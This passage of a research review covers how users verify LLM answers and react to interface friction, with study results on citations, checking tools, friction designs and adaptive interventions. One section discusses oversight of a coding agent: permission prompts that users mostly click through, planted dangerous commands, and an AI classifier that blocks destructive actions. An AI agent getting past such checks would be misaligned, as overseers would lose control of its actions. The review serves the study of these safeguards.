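| Accuracy with obvious fabrications | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |
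| Confidence in own rating, true answers | 3.91 | 4.09 | 4.32 |
| Overall opinion of the LLM | 3.55 | 3.34 | 3.33 |

Search results lowered people's belief in false answers without lowering their belief in true ones. The gap in belief between true answers and subtle fabrications about doubled, from 0.32 points to 0.62 when results were shown on the page and 0.74 when people ran their own searches. People got better at telling the two apart, probably because about 91 percent of the searches returned at least one correct answer. But people who had searched still rated subtle fabrications above the middle of the scale.

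People also rated true answers higher when they ran the search themselves, but not when the results were shown on the page. Nahar and colleagues found that people's own searches had not turned up better evidence. They suspect that people discount evidence when an AI system presents it to support its own answer.

The third group had to search, so the experiment shows what checking can do but not whether people would choose to do it. Companies may also hesitate to add such a feature, since both groups with search results thought less of the LLM.

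### Offering a check doesn't ensure that people use it

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar ran a preregistered experiment with 477 people who believed they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person submitted one prompt and got false information back, in some cases the claim that ginger can work better than chemotherapy against cancer. One version of the assistant had no verification feature, one had a small icon warning of possible errors, one had a verification button that people had to click before continuing, and one made the button optional.

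*Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State University news release, reports that nearly half of the participants verified the information when they had the option. Those who clicked the verification button found the information less credible, while the icon alone made no difference.

That rate of checking is encouraging, but these people were trying a new feature on a single answer, and they might click less often after using it many times. People who chose to click may also have been more doubtful to begin with, although this objection doesn't apply to those who were required to click. Because the assistant gave only false information, the experiment can't show whether the button would have helped people tell good health advice from bad.

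Visible sources can make a check seem unnecessary. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues asked 1,417 people in Germany which AI search answers about the 2024 European elections they would verify, varying the answers' disclaimers, cited sources, topic and accuracy. People mostly wanted to verify answers they already doubted. Neither disclaimers nor sources made them more likely to choose to verify an answer, and highly credible sources made them less likely to.

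These are stated intentions, and actual clicks might differ. But the result fits the rule, because a citation can reduce both the effort of checking and the user's estimate of the chance of error. In the illustration, the two-minute check stops being worthwhile once the user believes that fewer than about 4 percent of answers are wrong. Seeing a respected newspaper's name under an answer might be enough to persuade her of that, whether or not the article supports the answer.

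### How often people open the links

People in these experiments made little use of the links in AI answers. In Yazan and colleagues' data, only 1 percent of the non-AI pages that people opened came from the chatbot's own links, even though the researchers had kept only answers whose links all worked. Many people opened plenty of pages but reached them through a search, perhaps because the search button was right there or because they wanted a source that the chatbot hadn't picked.

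Link use varies a lot with the design. In Kim and colleagues' first experiment, people clicked a link on about a third of the questions. In the medical experiment on uncertainty scores, the reasoning diagram sharply reduced link clicks. Participants in all these studies knew that researchers would look at what they did, so the figures may not match everyday use.

Clicking a citation doesn't necessarily mean checking the answer, either. Li (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, reports that people who trust AI search more click more but spend less time evaluating the results. A company that counted citation clicks as verification could therefore overestimate how often people check answers. Better measures would be the time people spend on the source or the changes they make to their answer after reading it.

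### Taking the reader to the right passage

Many current products give users some help with checking, but the amount of work left to the user varies. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) describes how ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM place citations in the answer that lead to documents listed at the side. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that Gemini's "Double-check response" feature and the research tool Consensus show evidence in the same window. The research tool Elicit displays retrieved passages that closely match its answer.

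A reader given a link to a forty-page report still has to find the relevant sentence and decide whether it supports the claim. The link also doesn't show which claims are most likely to be wrong. *Spatial Visual Analytics* presents a tool meant to direct readers to the doubtful parts of a summary. This would combine the marker and the link from the illustration.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, measured how much time people save by checking an AI answer against selected passages instead of the full article. They gave 162 people 15 short AI answers to questions about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong. One group checked the answers against the full article, and another against the three paragraphs whose words best matched each answer. A third group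 saw an AI-written explanation of whether the answer was right.

We can use the paper's accuracy and acceptance rates to estimate the shares of wrong answers caught and right answers accepted, which it doesn't report.

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
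| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| All judgments correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Trust in the AI that wrote the answers, out of 7 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |

The paragraphs cut checking time by 28 percent, and people caught about as many errors as with the full article. They also found the task less demanding. This is the best evidence here that a design can make checking easier without making it less effective. It doesn't show that more people would check, because the researchers excluded those who hardly opened the material.

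The drawback of the paragraphs was that people rejected more right answers. Irons and colleagues suspect that people tended to reject an answer when the paragraphs didn't contain enough to confirm it. This would be a particular problem with lists and summaries, which can draw on a whole article. For those answers, people given the full text were the most accurate, though not significantly more accurate than people given the paragraphs.

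The simple rule leaves out such false alarms, which can matter a lot. If only 10 percent of the answers had been wrong and people had behaved the same way, the group with paragraphs would have judged about 84 percent of the answers correctly, while someone who accepted every answer unread would have judged 90 percent correctly. This comparison is a little harsh, because in real work people usually look again at an answer they reject, though that takes time too.

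Other tests of finer links are smaller or narrower. *Traceable Text* (2024) linked phrases in AI summaries to passages in the source text. With these links, readers answered questions about the text faster and more accurately, particularly when the summary contained hallucinations. The study used one kind of source and a narrow kind of question.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) tested whether interactive layouts help people find mistakes in a chain of reasoning. People found the exact faulty step 85.2 percent of the time with a layout called iGraph, compared with 66.1 percent when the reasoning was ordinary text. They were also slightly faster with iGraph, taking 57.9 seconds instead of 64.7.

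However, a design that saves time does not necessarily make checking easier. The highlighted facts in *HoT* cut the time that 63 students spent judging each answer by nearly 25 percent, to about 47 seconds, but they also tended to make wrong answers look right. The students may have saved some of that time by checking less.

### More evidence can also mean more work

*Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes an interface meant to let readers trace an AI answer back to its sources one easy step at a time. A reader clicks a sentence in the answer to see the separate claims it makes, then chooses a claim to see how many excerpts support or contradict it. From there, the reader can view the excerpts and then the page they come from. If an excerpt only cites another paper, the reader can often open the relevant part of that paper in the same place.

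Fifteen students spent ten minutes examining one claim with this tool and ten minutes examining another with a chatbot for questioning papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory to fit the evidence. A reviewer who didn't know which tool they had used gave the rewritten claims an average grade of 4.00 after use of the new tool and 2.87 after use of the chatbot. When using the chatbot, most students skipped the citation links in the original answer, and one said "the onus was on me" to think of questions from the opposing side.

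With the tool, people got more done in the same ten minutes. The study didn't measure whether the tool would lead them to reject more wrong answers or save them time. Outside a study, few people spend ten minutes on a single claim.

*PaperTrail* tested a similar idea, a claim-matching interface, with researchers at NASA, and it helped them less. The interface lowered their trust in the LLM but did not significantly reduce their reliance on it. They found it significantly less usable than ordinary citations, and they edited their AI-written drafts about as much with either one. On a scale where 1 means no edits, the drafts scored 0.75 with the interface and 0.73 with citations.

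That measure counts changed words, so it can't distinguish a corrected error from a rephrased sentence. Still, a display that breaks an answer into many claims gives people more to read, and these participants had about 20 minutes for each task. A more detailed check may be a greater burden than a cruder one for someone in a hurry, even if each step is easier.

### When the check is another AI answer

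Asking a second AI system whether the first one was right takes seconds, so it can reduce the effort of checking even if it misses many errors. Irons and colleagues found that people given AI explanations made the fastest judgments but caught only about 40 percent of the wrong answers. They trusted the explanations no more than other groups trusted the article or the paragraphs, but they put more trust in the AI that had written the answers.

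This was an unfavorable test of an AI checker. The researchers told participants that "a different AI" would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the explanations came from the same model that had written the answers, which the researchers had prompted to justify them. For some of the wrong answers, the model still explained why they were wrong. A separate model told to look for errors might do much better. But users of a commercial product usually can't see how the company has prompted its checking feature, so they could easily make the same mistake as these participants.

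Suppose again that 10 percent of answers are wrong and an error wastes 60 minutes. With the detection rates from this experiment, checking an answer against the paragraphs saves about 4.8 minutes on average and takes 33 seconds. Reading the AI explanation saves about 2.4 minutes and takes 25 seconds, so it is worth reading if the user has nothing else. But choosing it over the paragraphs shortens the check by eight seconds and gives up more than two minutes of expected benefit. Checking against the paragraphs causes more false alarms, but it is still the better choice unless each false alarm wastes more than about 18 minutes.

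Yazan and colleagues are more optimistic about second opinions from AI, and suggest other AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines, as an alternative way to verify answers. People who tended to consult these tools got more questions right overall. But in separate analyses, opening more AI sources was associated with higher accuracy when the first chatbot was right, and had no clear link with accuracy when it was wrong. When people opened more AI sources than usual for a question, they were also no more likely to get it right.

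So the second AI may have reassured people about right answers more than it helped them spot wrong ones. Two systems that search the same misleading web pages will often make the same mistake. If the second system repeats half of the first one's errors, comparing their answers can reveal at most the other half, no matter how carefully the user reads them.

Tools that find passages often rely on AI too. Attribution Gradients used GPT-5.1 to select excerpts and label them as supporting or contradicting a claim. *Traceable Text* warns that an incorrect link could make readers believe a claim has support when it doesn't. But readers can catch such a mistake by reading the passage, which they couldn't do if the tool gave only a verdict. Irons and colleagues relate this to older automation research, which found that automating the search for information usually helped people, while automating the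 decision made them worse at noticing errors.

### Who ends up doing the work

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that more computing power will keep lowering the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result will rise because expert time is scarce and the consequences of long, complex tasks take a while to appear. Companies then have an incentive to use the output unverified. The argument rests on a theoretical model, but it suggests that a link to a source passage, which helps people check a factual claim, will help much less with a business plan whose flaws take a year to appear.

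Moving the effort from many people to one can be an improvement. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, while every reader who wants to verify it has to reconstruct it. Suppose an author spends ten minutes attaching the supporting passages to an AI-assisted report, and this saves each of 50 readers four minutes. The group saves more than three hours overall. Without the passages, the author saves ten minutes, but each reader either spends four more minutes checking or doesn't check.

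Someone who uses a chatbot alone has to check its answers themselves, because there is no author to hand that work back to. *Alignment Debt* (2025) treats this checking as hidden work, and notes that researchers have paid less attention to the accumulated effort of routine checks than to high-stakes uses such as medicine and law. Its survey asked people whether they verify AI output and how many sources they consult when they do. These questions measure how much people say they check, but not how many errors they find.

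People don't necessarily spend the effort AI saves them on checking its answers. Blanchard and colleagues cite a survey by Lee and colleagues in which knowledge workers' confidence in AI was associated with less critical thinking, while confidence in their own skill at the task was associated with more. They also describe a study in which Liu and colleagues planted plausible misinformation in an LLM's answers and logged how 77 people used them for quizzes, summaries and trip planning. The people who relied on the answers most tended not to read the task carefully and to paste in whole paragraphs. Some of them hesitated over the misinformation before accepting it.

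## How users resist friction and adapt to it

When an AI interface adds a delay or an extra step, users may dislike it, switch to an easier tool, click through it, type something meaningless to get past it, or stop noticing it. Hospital software and computer security had these problems long before chatbots did, and the term "alert fatigue" comes from medicine. Experiments with AI interfaces provide direct evidence for some of these reactions but only hints of others.

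### Six kinds of friction in a chatbot

Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write eight paragraphs of 50 to 80 words each, on topics such as nuclear power and universal basic income. People wrote one paragraph with an ordinary chatbot, one without AI, and one with each of six designs:

- **Think Multiplier:** The prompt had to be at least 20 words long, and the reply was only about half as long as the prompt.
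- **User Echo:** People had to draft a tentative answer before the chatbot replied. It then commented on their draft and added ideas.
- **Hold Reveal:** The reply stayed blurred unless people held down the 1, 2, 9 and 0 keys together, which took both hands.
- **Timer Lockout:** People moved a slider to see the reply for 15 seconds, after which it disappeared again. They couldn't copy it.
- **Less is More:** The chatbot replied with one sentence at a time.
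- **Elenchus:** The chatbot gave no answers and only asked questions, like Socrates.

After each paragraph, people rated their workload on a standard questionnaire and, on a five-point scale, how strongly they felt the writing was their own. The table shows how much higher the ratings were than with the ordinary chatbot. All the differences were significant.

| | Added workload | Added sense of ownership |
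|---|---|---|
| Think Multiplier | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Timer Lockout | 5.65 | 1.21 |
| Elenchus | 5.59 | 2.25 |
| Less is More | 4.56 | 1.38 |
| Hold Reveal | 4.55 | 1.00 |
| No AI | 3.44 | 2.71 |
| User Echo | 2.13 | 1.04 |

Writing a paragraph took 3.2 minutes on average with the ordinary chatbot, 6.1 with Elenchus and 6.6 with Think Multiplier. All six designs took longer than writing without AI, and all but User Echo felt like more work. People free to choose would have had little reason to use these versions of the chatbot for such a short text unless the friction improved their writing. Participants didn't rate their own performance significantly higher with the friction, and the researchers didn't grade the paragraphs.

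The designs did help people remember what they had written. After an interview and 50 arithmetic problems, participants tried to reproduce their paragraphs. On a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.38 for the paragraph written with the ordinary chatbot and 0.88 for the one written without AI. Every design except User Echo significantly improved recall, and Elenchus improved it most, by 0.40. Chen and Gero suggest that User Echo helped less because the chatbot still supplied finished prose after people gave it a draft.

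In another test, people had to pick out a sentence they had written from among three decoys. They succeeded 63 percent of the time after using the ordinary chatbot and almost always after using Less is More or Elenchus. Only these two designs, neither of which gave people a full paragraph to adopt, improved the results significantly.

Ownership and memory are signs of involvement, but they don't show good judgment. The topics had no right answers and the researchers planted no errors, so the experiment can't show whether any of these designs would reduce overreliance.

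### How people adapted

People changed how they worked to suit each design. With Less is More, some asked for a thesis, then a claim, then evidence, and they sent 6.0 prompts on average instead of 2.1. With User Echo, people often stated their own position and had the chatbot build on it. When the reply kept disappearing, they asked for shorter replies they could remember. With Timer Lockout, one person gave up on the reply and said, "I just wrote it myself."

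Others met the requirement without doing the thinking it was meant to encourage. In Think Multiplier, one participant padded ordinary requests with long strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in text that the chatbot had written earlier. During development, Chen and Gero learned that people could easily get around a length rule, so they added a check for repetition, but the check didn't stop these workarounds.

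This is direct evidence that some users give an AI interface perfunctory input, although it involves only two people. It suggests that people can easily meet requirements about an input's form, such as its length, without thinking. Requiring people to justify accepting an answer would have the same weakness if the software checked only that they had typed something.

### Why the same constraint helped some people and obstructed others

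Elenchus improved ownership and recall more than any other friction design, but participants disagreed about it. One found its questions gave useful directions for thinking. Another had already chosen an argument and wanted facts to support it, so the questions got in the way. A third considered such questions useful for studying but wanted them to be optional for writing.

Chen and Gero conclude that friction helps when it makes people do thinking that their task still needs. It gets in the way when they have already done that thinking, or when the effort goes into operating the interface. Hold Reveal and Timer Lockout often made people spend effort on the interface. One participant described being preoccupied with the "sudden loss of info" instead of developing ideas.

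People's usual way of working also affects how they respond to friction. In *Drag or Traction*, Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues (2026) gave six designers an AI tool for generating ideas. Different versions hid every second word, revealed the text slowly, or described ideas in cryptic metaphors. One designer already scanned AI text for keywords, so the missing words hardly bothered her. Another normally copied whole passages and found every version annoying.

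The researchers suggest that people who most need friction may be least likely to accept it. The designer who disliked every version had pasted the AI's text unchanged when nothing prevented it. This is plausible and fits the psychological theory of reactance, in which people push back when they feel something threatens their freedom. But the evidence comes from only six people, who all saw the versions in the same order. The one who gave up on the metaphors, which came last, may simply have been tired.

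### Dislike and abandonment

Chen and Gero's participants reacted more strongly to friction than those in the meal experiment, who weren't significantly less willing to use forcing functions. Compared with the ordinary chatbot, frustration rose by about 7.5 points with Think Multiplier and Timer Lockout, but by only 2.3 with User Echo. User Echo is the closest of the six designs to having people answer before they see the AI's suggestion, so that common forcing function need not be especially annoying. People objected most when the effort seemed out of proportion to the help. One complained about having to "supply 100 words to get back 50 words".

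It is harder to say whether users who dislike friction stop using the product. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva says that users of consumer products "typically abandon systems that impose cognitive demands", even when those demands improve decisions. He expects professionals in fields such as healthcare and law to be more willing to accept friction. These are his expert judgments, and the article cites no data on abandonment.

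The article adds that professionals may tend to enjoy thinking more, and cites the Need for Cognition results from the meal experiment. It reports a similar pattern from a Beijing Normal University study of how skeptical 1,000 students were of ChatGPT's answers. A general willingness to think reportedly mattered more than wanting to know whether a particular claim was accurate. The article gives no title or figures for the study, which, as described, adds little to the limited evidence on Need for Cognition and doesn't show that anyone abandoned a tool.

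Some people use outside AI tools even when researchers tell them not to. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, excluded 7 of their 54 participants for apparently doing so. Nothing suggests that friction drove them away, but users can easily open another chatbot in a new browser tab. A proper test of abandonment would let people switch freely between versions with and without friction over several weeks.

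### Clicking through and ceasing to notice

The largest body of data on users clicking through prompts comes from Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic. In manual mode, it asks for permission before running certain commands on the user's computer. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of these requests.

That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too. So Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding task. Partway through, the vendor replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, rejected it.

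Testers rejected about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This looks like habituation, in which people respond less to something the more often they see it. The comparison is imperfect because each tester saw one dangerous command, and those who got through 50 requests may have been faster clickers from the start. Habituation can't explain most of the failures, because more than four in five testers missed the command even early on.

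Sixty-two percent of users have also, at some point, switched off permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Many of these users are presumably professional programmers, so people don't necessarily tolerate friction just because they are doing professional work.

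The same users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents for approval. They may pay more attention to plans because plans appear less often and involve a real choice. But users can also reject a plan because they want something different, so the rejection rate doesn't show that they are good at finding errors in plans.

Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published these figures to support replacing most of the requests with an automatic check. The testers' own projects were also not at risk. Still, the test with planted commands is the most direct evidence here that people click through a safety step in an AI tool. The closest medical evidence in this literature is the trial of the SLOW checklist, which users may also have clicked through.

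The case that users habituate to ordinary warnings under chatbot answers, such as Bo and colleagues' disclaimer, still rests mostly on analogy with alerts such as permission requests. A disclaimer under every answer might lose its effect faster than a permission request, because users don't have to respond to it.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) questions whether people will learn when to trust AI agents as they did with search engines. It argues that a search engine returns pages for people to judge, whereas an agent takes actions for people to authorize, often as part of a long plan that they must follow while it runs. The Claude Code results also show that people can adapt badly, since testers with more practice at approving requests caught fewer dangerous ones.

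### Who pays for friction

Companies have a commercial reason to avoid friction even when it works. Suppose a step adds ten seconds to each answer and prevents one error per 200 answers, and each error wastes an hour. Over 200 answers, the step takes 33 minutes and saves 60. But the user notices the delay 200 times and never sees the error that the step prevented. If she switches to a faster chatbot, the company that added the step loses a customer.

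If a colleague would have spent 45 of those 60 minutes, the user spends 33 minutes to save herself 15. She would be better off leaving, although she and her colleague together would be better off if she stayed. The provider suffers if it annoys her, but most of the harm from errors falls on her and other people.

Legal liability can make a company bear some of the cost of its users' mistakes. *Adjust for Trust* suggests that a company selling an AI assistant to clinicians might therefore worry more about overreliance than underreliance. Employers may also accept friction that individual users wouldn't, because they pay for their employees' mistakes. Claude Code, for example, lets an administrator lock the permission mode across an organization.

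Even employers can't count on their staff to comply. Anthropic reports that the payroll company Gusto adopted the automatic check partly because constant permission requests were pushing its engineers to bypass permissions altogether. In such cases, removing a step that people ignore may be safer and more popular, provided something else catches the errors.

### Interrupting only when the stakes are high

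The main response to these problems is to use friction selectively. When interruptions are fewer and each is more likely to matter, people have less reason to resent or ignore them.

In Claude Code's new default, auto mode, a separate AI classifier checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. The agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the tool returns to manual approval.

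Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the experiment, or 89 percent. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so having them approve every command as well would have raised the total to 943. But the test included only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often auto mode interrupts people over safe ones.

The stakes of a chatbot's answer are harder to judge. Software can recognize that a command deletes a database, but a question about a drug dose might come from a student revising for an exam or from a parent with a sick child. A system that treated every medical question as urgent would bring back much of the unnecessary friction.

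### Selecting by the AI's uncertainty or the user's skill

*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a design that always shows the AI's prediction but adds a yellow flag when the model is uncertain. The flag gives users a reason to pause but leaves them free to decide. The design assumes that the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated, so, like highlighting, it doesn't flag wrong predictions to which the model assigns high confidence.

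In *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions*, Collins, Chen and colleagues (2024) based friction on the user's skill. They gave 100 people 60 multiple-choice questions on foreign policy, mathematics, computer science and biology, and let them click a button to see an LLM's answer. In the group with friction, people who had outscored the model on a short quiz about a topic had to click a second button, shown with a reminder of both scores, to see its answers on that topic.

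The extra click significantly reduced how often people looked at the AI's answers but didn't significantly change their accuracy. These results don't show that people became better at rejecting the AI's wrong answers. The experiment recorded only final answers, so it couldn't show when the AI had changed someone's mind.

The friction also affected questions to which it didn't apply. Nobody in that group did well enough on the biology quiz to get the second button on biology questions, yet the group looked at fewer AI answers to those questions. The reminders may have lowered people's opinion of the AI in general or raised their confidence in themselves. Either way, selective friction could discourage people from using the AI on topics where it is more accurate than they are.

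### Selecting by signs of uncritical acceptance

*Adjust for Trust* reports encouraging results for adaptive friction. Participants answered 30 questions with AI advice, learned the right answer after each one, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In one experiment with science questions, participants whose trust was above 8 had to wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before they could decide. The wait reduced overreliance and improved accuracy when trust was that high.

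Another intervention gave users reasons why the AI might be wrong. Showing these reasons only when users' trust in the AI was high cut overreliance at those moments by 10 to 23 percent and raised accuracy by 8 to 20 percent, including among doctors making diagnoses. Showing them with every answer generally helped less. When the AI was overconfident, people who always saw the reasons did worse at moments of high trust than people who never saw them. The researchers think people may examine such reasons less closely when they see them all the time.

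A later experiment tested the approach with a real model, Llama 3.1, and 30 people in each group. People with high trust saw an argument for the other option if the model had produced one, and people with low trust saw an argument for the model's answer. At moments of high trust, overreliance fell from 56.4 to 42.4 percent. At moments of low trust, underreliance fell from 65.1 to 44.4 percent. These results suggest that people got better at telling when to rely on the model and didn't just rely on it less, although the two improvements came from different moments.

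Ordinary chatbot users don't rate their trust after every answer and often never learn whether the answer was right. The researchers tried to estimate trust from session data, such as how often the AI had recently been correct. Their methods detected high or low trust poorly, scoring at most 0.5 on a measure where 1 is perfect.

People's behavior might provide better clues. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*) ran the experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, which had 77 participants and planted misinformation. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers divided the records into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar stretches, and looked for groups in which people had kept many or few of the errors.

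They found five patterns:

- **Copying:** In trip planning, people who overrelied more pasted text five or six times a minute, usually whole paragraphs. Those who overrelied less pasted one to three times and often edited the text.
- **Reading the task:** People who overrelied less often read the instructions closely before turning to the chatbot.
- **Switching:** When ranking items for survival on the moon or in a desert, people who overrelied more went back to the chatbot for each item. Others read its answer once and then worked alone.
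- **Editing:** People who overrelied more moved quickly to obvious places on the page and pasted long passages. Others made small changes to particular words.
- **Hesitating:** Some people paused and questioned the chatbot about a doubtful answer, then accepted it anyway.

The interface could respond differently to each pattern, for example by highlighting names and numbers to check when a user pastes heavily, or suggesting a web search when a user keeps asking about the same doubt. Liu and colleagues haven't tested these responses, and they say they have too little data to build a model that predicts overreliance. Their method also kept only groups of behavior that held up in the test data, so those data can't show how well the patterns would work with new users.

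The chatbot gave misinformation in all three tasks, so pasting a summary unchanged meant keeping its errors. The same behavior would be efficient if the summary were correct. People in a hurry might also skip the instructions whether or not they trusted the AI. A detector based on these patterns could identify quick acceptance, but it would need separate evidence about the answer to tell whether accepting it was a mistake.

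Welzel and Vincent propose a milder response, an interface that shows writers how much of their text resembles the AI's suggestion. Four students who tried it became more aware of what they had reused. The interface leaves the decision to the writer, but it has the same limitation, since text can resemble an AI's suggestion and still be right.

### Unlocking help after people engage

Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026), in *Who Thinks First?*, tested a design that responds to what people write instead of how long they wait. The 398 participants wrote an essay about the four-day workweek from four source summaries. In the main condition, the chatbot only guided people's thinking until another AI system judged that their draft contained a position and at least one supporting claim. The chatbot then offered to write text for them. Strings of repeated letters shouldn't satisfy this requirement,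 but text from another chatbot could.

A comparison group got the same help after the same delays, regardless of what they had written. Of two other groups, one had an ordinary chatbot and the other had no AI. Everyone then worked without AI to judge eight short passages about the same sources. Half of the passages misreported the evidence or drew a conclusion it didn't support.

People who had to engage first spent more time writing and less time judging the passages than those with the ordinary chatbot, and total time didn't differ significantly. They also sent more prompts, so the friction didn't discourage them from using the AI. Compared with people who had the same delay regardless of effort, they judged the passages faster, found errors about equally well, and were better at identifying the type of error.

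This suggests that engagement has a benefit that waiting alone doesn't. However, the researchers recruited the group with matched delays later instead of assigning people to it at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Also, the main gain was in speed, and the passages came after the essay, so the result doesn't show that people accepted fewer errors from the chatbot while writing.

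### Friction that users did not choose

People can reasonably object to friction even when it works. Someone who wants a quick answer about a film may resent having to guess first, and a designer rarely knows her purposes better than she does. Some friction is deceptive. *Adjust for Trust* tested a ten-second message saying that the AI was thinking, although it was doing no extra reasoning. The message didn't help, and users who discovered such a trick might trust honest messages less. The researchers also warn that a system that can track users' trust could exploit it to manipulate them.

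One defense of friction is that an interface without it also influences people, by making it easiest to accept the AI's answer. Collins and colleagues argue that friction respects freedom more than blocking does, because people can still get the answer. Another defense is that errors can also hurt people who had no say in how the user worked, such as a patient or a client.

Letting people turn friction off answers much of the objection to it. Kocaballi and colleagues recommend explaining the purpose of friction and allowing people to opt out. Many of Chen and Gero's participants wanted to switch between questions and direct help as their work changed. OpenAI offers an optional Study Mode in ChatGPT that guides people through problems step by step. But the people who accept answers least critically may also be the first to turn friction off.

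The case for letting users decide whether to check an AI's work is strongest when a mistake would harm only them, and an employer or professional body has better grounds for requiring a check when it would harm others. Some users already make this distinction. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who dislikes clicking "approve" and uses auto mode for all his own code, but reviews the agent's work himself when it affects other teams.
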